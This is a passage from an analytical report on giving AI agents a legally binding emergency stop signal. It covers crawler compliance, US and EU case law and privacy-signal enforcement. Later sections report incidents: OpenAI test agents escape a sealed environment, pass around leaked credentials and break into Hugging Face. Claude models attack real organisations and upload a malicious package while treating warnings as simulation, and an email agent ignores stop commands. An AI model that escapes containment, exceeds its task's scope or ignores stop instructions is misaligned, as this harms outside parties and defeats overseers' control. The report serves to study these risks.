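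McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced, but stresses that it decides little. The court said it was not creating a legal regime for agents. It left open tort claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the result might differ for an agent with another design. If an agent's browser runs in its operator's cloud, the operator's computers do contact the shop, so one of two agents that place the same order could violate the statute while the other does not.

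The outcome is a problem for anyone who wants to use the CFAA to back a stop signal. Perplexity's servers supply every instruction the assistant follows, so Perplexity could halt all the assistants at once. But the court identified the users, who each control a single browser, as the ones with access. If shopping agents built this way began placing unwanted orders, the company best able to stop them would probably not be liable under the CFAA for letting them continue, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

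Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the appeal depended on what those servers did.

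Over the same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had already lost its main argument under hacking law, so it addressed the message to its customers, with whom it had a contract.

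### Contracts and promises

A contract binds only those who accept it. Amazon's customers accept its conditions when they open an account, but a crawler can fetch a public page without agreeing to anything, and robots.txt has no mechanism for obtaining agreement. A site can still sue a company for tortious interference if the company induces the site's customers to break their agreements, but it must show that the company knew of the agreements and caused the breach.

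A website can win a contract claim against a scraper even when a hacking claim fails. In a case that began in 2017, LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ Labs from scraping its public profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping public data is probably not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended that December with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

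Reddit is trying a similar route against Anthropic. It sued in a San Francisco state court in June 2025 over the alleged scraping of its posts to train Claude, claiming breach of contract, trespass, tortious interference, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Anthropic, which disputes the claims, moved the case to federal court, arguing that they were really copyright claims. If so, federal copyright law would displace them, and Reddit would have difficulty suing for copyright infringement instead because its users generally own the copyright in their posts.

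On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court, without deciding whether Anthropic had done anything wrong. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) attributes the ruling largely to Reddit's user agreements and technical safeguards, which protect interests other than copyright. Anthropic repeated its argument in state court in August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

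As part of its case, Reddit alleges that Anthropic broke California's ban on fraudulent business practices by publicly saying it honoured robots.txt while its software ignored the file on Reddit. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026) reports that this allegation was one of the reasons the judge treated the unfair-competition claim as separate from copyright. On this theory, a company has a duty to follow robots.txt only if it has told people that it will.

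Regulators have punished a broken privacy promise before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had placed tracking cookies on the machines of people using Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. The FTC could demand a penalty because Google was already under an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices.

Liability for broken promises is probably the easiest way for US law to support a voluntary signal, because it needs no new statute. But a company can avoid this liability by making no promise. ByteDance seems to have made no promise about Bytespider that a court could enforce, and a site owner could hardly claim to have been misled about ChatGPT-User's visits after OpenAI withdrew its promise. If courts start to enforce such promises, a cautious legal department may advise against making them. If an emergency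 stop depended on operators volunteering, they would get the same advice.

### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 4(3), that permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content online. A company that mines a reserved work without a licence or another exception infringes copyright.

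The signal therefore has legal effect. It withdraws a permission that the company would otherwise have, so unlike a measure under section 1201, it doesn't have to block anyone. The disputes are about which signals have this effect.

A refusal can fail legally because it is too specific. DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service, and pointed to their robots.txt files, which excluded a few named AI bots, including GPTBot. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome. Under that approach, publishers that refuse only the crawlers they know about may have no legal claim of this kind against the others.

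German courts have considered whether plain English can be machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a public dataset for AI training. The picture agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading, but only in ordinary prose. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders can't opt out of. The court remarked in passing that prose might well count as machine-readable now that AI can understand it.

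The Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but took a stricter view of the terms. It found that Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021 could have found and acted on such a clause automatically. Because the test depends on the technology of the time, the same sentence might bind a company that scrapes today. Claude, for example, acted on such a sentence in Adobe's robots.txt.

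The directive also requires the rightsholder to make the reservation, and a website owner may not be the rightsholder, as in Reddit's case. Where a platform such as Shoptet added the refusal by default, an AI company could argue that the shopkeepers have not expressly reserved anything, a question courts have not yet settled.

Beyond copyright law, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations. To meet this duty, signatories of the Code of Practice for such models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commit to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it, and to respect other widely adopted machine-readable protocols. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

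Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the duty in the Act some other way. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

Koster and colleagues wrote the standard as a request, and these rules let a regulator check whether crawlers follow it. But the Code's commitment covers only crawlers that collect training data, so it does not settle the dispute over user-triggered fetchers. It also adopts RFC 9309 as written, so a crawler that uses a day-old copy of robots.txt still complies.

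### Two browser signals, one with a law behind it

Websites have also received voluntary signals. Two of these were almost identical technically, but the law backed only one of them.

Do Not Track was a single line, "DNT: 1", that a browser added to each request to ask a site not to track the user. Privacy researchers proposed it in 2009, the FTC's staff backed the idea in 2010, and the major browsers adopted it over the next few years. Websites had no duty to comply. California passed a law in 2013 that required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but it allowed them to ignore the signal if they said so.

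The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, convened a working group in 2011 to define the signal. Advertisers and privacy advocates never really agreed on what "tracking" covered. In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and advertising companies replied that a default did not express anyone's choice. Someone who helped draft the standard wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server that made it ignore the signal from that browser.

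A few companies honoured Do Not Track, including Twitter, which stopped in 2017. The working group closed in January 2019, citing the lack of adoption. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because sites could use the signal to help recognise users, and Firefox removed it in 2025.

Global Privacy Control appeared in 2020 and is also a single line, "Sec-GPC: 1", but California's privacy law already gave residents the right to tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information. Regulations under that law require businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request, whether or not they have agreed to honor it, so users do not have to fill in a form at each site.

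California has brought several cases that involved the signal:

| Date | Company | Amount | Alleged failure involving the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Did not process opt-outs sent through it |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Went on sharing data after users opted out, including through it |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Did not honour opt-out signals |
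| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Applied the opt-out too narrowly across a user's devices and services |

Each case involved other violations, so the amounts were not for ignoring the signal alone. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut also announced a joint investigation of businesses that seemed to be ignoring it.

The effect on compliance is harder to establish. A team led by Sebastian Zimmeck at Wesleyan University crawled more than 11,000 websites three times between December 2023 and April 2024, sending the signal and reading the codes that sites use to record whether a visitor has opted out. Fewer than half of the sites whose codes the team could read fully registered the opt-out, and the share hardly changed over the five months. The first crawl came more than a year after the Sephora settlement, so the study can't show what that settlement changed. Still,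 a binding rule and a well-publicised penalty had clearly not produced near-universal compliance.

By that measure Global Privacy Control did far better than Do Not Track, but the legal duty was not the only difference. The statute defined "sell" and "share", so the signal's designers avoided the argument over definitions that had stalled the W3C group. The newer signal also restricts sites less, since a site that honours it may still track visitors for its own purposes. By 2020 many sites had bought consent-management software, and a vendor could add support for all its customers at once. Each of these would have helped even without penalties, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the legal duty contributed.

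The history of defaults suggests that the legal duty to obey mattered. Some privacy-focused browsers turn on Global Privacy Control for everyone, just as Microsoft did with Do Not Track. California's regulators accept that choosing such a browser is a choice to opt out, so businesses cannot ignore the signal just because it was on by default. The state has since passed a law that requires every browser to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

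A general law can sometimes give legal force to a signal that no specific rule covers. In 2023 a Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn for telling users that it did not respond to Do Not Track, because the signal could be a valid objection under European data protection law. By then few browsers or websites supported the signal.

### What a binding stop signal would need

A legislature that wanted to give an emergency stop legal force would have to define the signal before anyone sent it. California could tie Global Privacy Control to acts its statute already defined. A stop on "placing orders" would need a definition that covered subscriptions, reservations and half-completed orders, or operators would interpret it in their own favour.

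**Who has to obey** is harder to settle for agents than for crawlers. An agent may involve a model provider, a company that builds the product, a host and a user. If a statute doesn't say which of them is responsible, a court has to work it out afterwards from how the software works, as the Ninth Circuit did. The sensible choice would usually be whoever can halt the agent. For Comet that is Perplexity. For an open-weight model on a private computer it is the user, who may not know that the duty exists.

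The authorities also have to be able to **detect disobedience**. Anyone can test a website's response to Global Privacy Control by visiting it with the signal on and watching where the data goes. An outsider can't run a similar test of whether an agent has stopped unless the agent identifies itself to the sites it visits. Regulators could instead require operators to keep logs and run drills, as they do in some other industries, but that works only for operators they know about.

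The **penalty** has to outweigh the gain from carrying on. If G is what an operator gains by ignoring a stop, q the chance that the authorities catch it and F the fine, then a purely self-interested operator obeys when

qF > G.

If an agent business earns $50,000 an hour, it gains $200,000 by ignoring a four-hour stop. If regulators catch one offender in 20, the fine has to exceed $4 million to deter it, which is more than any of the California settlements in the table. A well-known operator could probably be deterred by a smaller fine, because it also cares about its reputation and about customers who want their money back. An anonymous operator's chance of being caught is close to zero, so no realistic fine would be enough.

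The law would also need to protect operators that obey. An operator that halts because of a false alarm may break its contracts with customers whose bookings fall through. Unless the statute excused such breaches, the operator's lawyers would have to weigh the liability for stopping against the liability for ignoring the signal, with little time to decide.

Legal penalties act on the people who decide what software to build around the model, so their effect doesn't depend on how the agent responds to legal warnings. Those responses varied between models in ScrapeBench.

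### Why a lawsuit comes too late

Few plaintiffs are more capable than Amazon, which knew whom to sue, had warned the defendant beforehand and could afford any lawyer. It still took Amazon 125 days from filing the suit to get an injunction, and the appeals court suspended the injunction before it took effect. In 125 days, a thousand shopping agents that each placed an unwanted order every ten minutes would place 18 million orders.

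A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side first. But the judge needs a named defendant within the court's authority and evidence that the defendant's agents are causing the harm. The order binds the parties and anyone who has notice of it and acts in concert with them. If agents from a dozen companies in three countries misbehave together, somebody has to identify all 12 companies, find the right courts and serve each order, and the companies then have to carry the orders out. An agent could keep running during all of this if nobody can identify its operator.

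Damages and fines come even later. They can compensate a shop or its customers, and they serve as a warning to other operators, but they don't recall any orders. hiQ agreed to a permanent injunction more than five years after its dispute with LinkedIn reached court.

A legal duty can affect an emergency only if operators have acted on it beforehand. When a browser sends Global Privacy Control to a site that complies, the site automatically stops selling that visitor's data. Someone wrote the code for this months earlier because California could fine the company for leaving it out.

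## What the crawler record predicts about an emergency stop

A court can punish an operator after an emergency, but the harm continues until someone halts the agents. The crawler record is the best available data on how many operators would halt them when asked. But some differences between crawling and an emergency make obedience more likely, and others make it less likely.

### Where the comparison holds

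With both robots.txt and an emergency stop, the harmed party sends the signal and the operator loses something by obeying it. An AI company that obeys a publisher's crawler ban loses access to the pages, while an agent company that obeys a shop's stop loses the orders and may have to explain to customers why their groceries haven't arrived. Since the shop bears none of these losses, it may ask for a longer stop than the operator thinks necessary.

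Operators can also withdraw from either arrangement. OpenAI ended its promise about ChatGPT-User by editing a page of documentation, and site owners could see the effect in their logs because the fetcher visits every day. An emergency signal might go unused for a year, so if an operator disconnected it after a false alarm or broke the connection during a software update, outsiders might not find out until the next emergency. Regular drills would reveal the problem, but each drill would interrupt customers' work.

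Operators that don't want to comply can also hide. An agent that uses an ordinary browser could ignore a stop signal without being noticed, just as a disguised crawler can ignore a robots.txt ban.

### Where it breaks down

A crawler that robots.txt bars from one site can carry on with the next, but an agent that obeys an emergency stop leaves its user's job unfinished. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested almost never gave up a job because of a ban. So where obedience depends on a language model, the crawler record probably overstates how likely an agent is to obey an emergency stop.

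The crawler record may understate how willing operators would be to obey an emergency stop. Ignoring robots.txt gains an operator pages every day, whereas a single four-hour stop in a year takes up less than 0.05% of its running time. In an accident, the operator's customers are among the victims, and it will face refunds and lawsuits if it lets the agents continue. A company that ignores robots.txt as a matter of policy might therefore well obey an emergency stop. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who use agents to do harm on purpose.

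A few large companies also run much of the traffic, so someone could telephone them. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, attributes 69.1% of the AI-driven traffic it observed in 2025 to OpenAI, 16.3% to Meta and 10.8% to Anthropic. Emmons (2025) found that four vendors made more than 90% of AI bot requests on the network of Akamai, a content delivery company, though OpenAI's share was only 42.4%. Cloudflare's data look much less concentrated, but they cover all bot traffic, including search crawlers. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses those data, gives Google 27.3% of the traffic in September 2026, Meta 17.5%, Anthropic 7.3% and OpenAI 4.7%.

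These figures don't show who runs the agents. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that training crawlers make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, while traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. Bot-detection systems miss many agents that work through ordinary browsers. Three phone calls might halt most of the declared AI traffic but miss many of the agents placing orders.

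The companies that are easiest to telephone are also the most likely to obey a published signal. The signal would add most for operators that nobody knows how to contact, but those operators have the worst record of obedience.

### Estimating the share of harm halted

A signal halts an agent only if the agent or its operator receives it, accepts it as genuine and obeys it. For each group of agents, let s be the group's share of the harm, and let r, a and o be the chances of receiving, accepting and obeying. The share of all harm halted is

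H = sum over all groups of (s × r × a × o).

In the hypothetical shopping emergency, an hour after someone publishes a stop, large vendors' agents are placing unwanted orders by accident. Scripts that individuals or small firms carelessly wrote and left running are adding to the damage. People who want the harm to continue are running hostile agents.

| Group | Receives (r) | Accepts (a) | Obeys (o) | Chance of halting |
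|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendors' agents | 0.9 (assumed) | 0.9 (assumed) | 1.0 (from crawler tests) | 0.81 |
| Careless scripts | Included in o | Included in o | 0.01 (from crawler tests) | 0.01 |
| Hostile agents | 0.5 (assumed) | Included in o | 0.05 (from KillBench) | 0.025 |

The vendors' 1.0 is the score GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and ChatGPT-User achieved under the full ban at Duke. It is generous, since other large companies' bots scored far lower. The two assumed values hold only if vendors check for the signal every few minutes and have already installed the issuer's key.

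Kim and colleagues recorded scores under the full ban for several generic tools that programmers use in scripts to fetch pages. Python-requests scored 0.007, headless Chrome 0.011 and Go-http-client 0.012, while Axios and Apache-httpclient scored zero. These scores mainly show that such programs hardly ever read the file, so treating the scores as a 1% chance of halting is a rough guess.

Operators of hostile agents would not subscribe to a stop signal, so probably only text in a web page would reach their agents. The legal notice's halt rate averages just under 6% across the agents that Lee and colleagues configured to resist such text and the model without safety training. Those agents were sure to see the notice, but the table assumes that only half of hostile agents would come across it on the open web.

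The result depends heavily on who is causing the harm:

| Emergency | Vendors' share of harm | Scripts' share | Hostile agents' share | Harm halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 90% | 8% | 2% | 73% |
| Mixed | 40% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| Attack | 10% | 20% | 70% | 10% |

These shares are also assumptions, and traffic data can't replace them. PPC Land reports that about a third of bot traffic is classed as malicious, while HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) finds that malicious automation is about as common as benign automation. Both figures measure activity rather than damage, and a single fraudulent payment can do more harm than a million page requests.

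In the accident, how quickly agents receive the signal matters most. If the vendors' agents checked for it once a day, only about 4% would have received it after an hour, and the share of harm halted would fall from 73% to less than 4%. In the attack, better compliance by vendors hardly helps. Even if every vendor's agent halted at once, the share of harm halted would rise only from 10% to 12%.

### Why average compliance is misleading

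Suppose large vendors run 90% of the agents, careless scripts make up 8% and hostile agents 2%. The signal then halts 73% of all agents. If the hostile 2% cause 70% of the harm, as in the attack, it halts only 10% of the harm. An issuer could therefore report the 73% truthfully and still mislead people about how much harm the signal had prevented.

The difference between the two figures is a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together:

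share of harm halted = average chance of halting + covariance of harm and chance of halting,

where each agent's harm is expressed as a multiple of the average agent's. In this example the covariance is −0.63, and 0.73 − 0.63 = 0.10.

The covariance between harm and compliance is negative when the most harmful agents are the least likely to halt. This should be expected in an attack, because the attacker decides whether the agent obeys a stop signal. In an accident nobody chose the harm, so the covariance could be close to zero. Average compliance rates are therefore a better guide to accidents than to attacks, though they still leave out software that researchers can't identify.

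### Activity that spreads

Harmful activity can also recruit more agents. An agent that follows planted instructions might copy them into product reviews, where other agents read and follow them. Suppose each agent sets off R others, and a signal halts a share H of the agents before they can do so. Each generation is then R × (1 − H) times the size of the one before. Growth ends only when this number is below one, which means

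H > 1 − 1/R.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how much of a population a vaccine has to protect.

| Others set off by each agent (R) | Share the signal must halt |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

A modest difference in compliance can therefore determine whether an outbreak grows or dies out. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 agents and R is 3. If the signal halts 50% of agents, each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last, and the tenth new generation contains nearly 5,800 agents. If it halts 70%, each generation is 10% smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after reaching a total of about 1,000 agents.

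If agents spread the activity in proportion to the harm they do, the 73% estimated for the accident would end growth even when R is 3. With R at 1.5, the 10% estimated for the attack would only slow growth, so that the number of agents doubled every 2.3 generations instead of every 1.7.

The formula assumes that agents of all kinds trigger one another. If hostile agents mainly recruit other hostile agents, a signal that halts 2.5% of them leaves their numbers growing almost as fast as before, no matter how many of the vendors' agents stop. The signal also has to arrive before an agent passes the activity on. If agents check for the signal every five minutes, one that passes the activity on within a minute will usually do so before its next check.

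Agents at one company have already spread harmful methods to each other. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 a research agent that couldn't obtain a file left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. On 10 July one agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials that it had found online, and agents in later tests could use them. The report doesn't include the numbers needed to estimate R.

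### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was giving these agents cybersecurity tests in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. From 8 July they got out through a flaw in the package store. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, looking for material to help them pass the tests. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

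Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware reports that containment took two days from detection. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day that its models were probably involved.

This is a good argument for a published signal, because Hugging Face had nobody to call. But it would have worked only if OpenAI had connected its test environment to the signal, and an operator has little reason to do that for a system it believes is sealed. In such accidents, the chance that the system receives the signal could be close to zero instead of the 0.9 in the table.

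OpenAI's earlier decisions also weaken the assumption that an operator will want to end an accident. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the package store failed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet again. OpenAI presumably did not want its models attacking another company, but its staff did not recognise how serious the early signs were.

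### Claude models that attacked real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and in September Anthropic added a fourth. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

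Nobody could have sent a stop signal in time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, reacted fastest. Its security systems removed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and by then 15 outside systems had run it. The removal did not stop the model, which was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

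Anthropic began its search on 23 July, and that same day it found suspicious transcripts and halted all its cybersecurity tests. This supports the view that a large vendor will stop an accident once it recognises one.

Anthropic's researchers also tested how the models would have responded to a stop. They restarted the recorded runs near the harmful actions, with new text inserted. One text reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope:

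| Model's own turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

A stop that an agent reads only once can thus become much less effective within a few steps. If stopping the vendors' agents in the accident depended on their obeying such a text, it would halt 66% of the harm at the reminder's best rate and 29% at its rate after three turns. Halting 29% would not end growth even when R is 1.5. Operators could repeat the text at every step or use code to pause the agent.

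The source of the text also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. In replays of the unchanged record, it acted against the company 69% of the time. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information. A firmer prohibition in the user's part of the conversation cut it to zero. Stronger wording may explain part of the difference, but *Unfinished-Bench* found a similar gap between rules in documents and rules from the user.

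Mythos 5 also discounted warnings because it kept concluding that the internet it had reached was simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for part of the exercise. Stronger hints that the systems were real did little to change its behavior. It gave up its original route only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A model that reaches this conclusion could dismiss an emergency notice as part of the simulation too.

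All these rates come from short replays of edited records, so they may not match what the models would do over a whole run. The researchers also chose moments when the models were close to doing harm, which makes the replays a severe test.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for another way to finish and broke into an outside party's machine. When the researchers offered a different model a way to end its task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. An obedient model can therefore still do harm if the software around it has no working way to stop.

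### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, and Yue had to run to a Mac mini to stop the agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. It had lost the original instruction during compaction, when the software shortens an agent's history to make room for more.

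The published accounts seem to be based on Yue's own posts. They agree that the agent did not obey, but differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the database describes an attempt to delete them.

Yue had advantages that a shop under attack would lack. Yue knew which agent was responsible, noticed the problem while it was happening and, as the agent's user, had the authority to stop it. Yue's commands still failed, and Yue could end the deletions only because the computer was close enough to run to.
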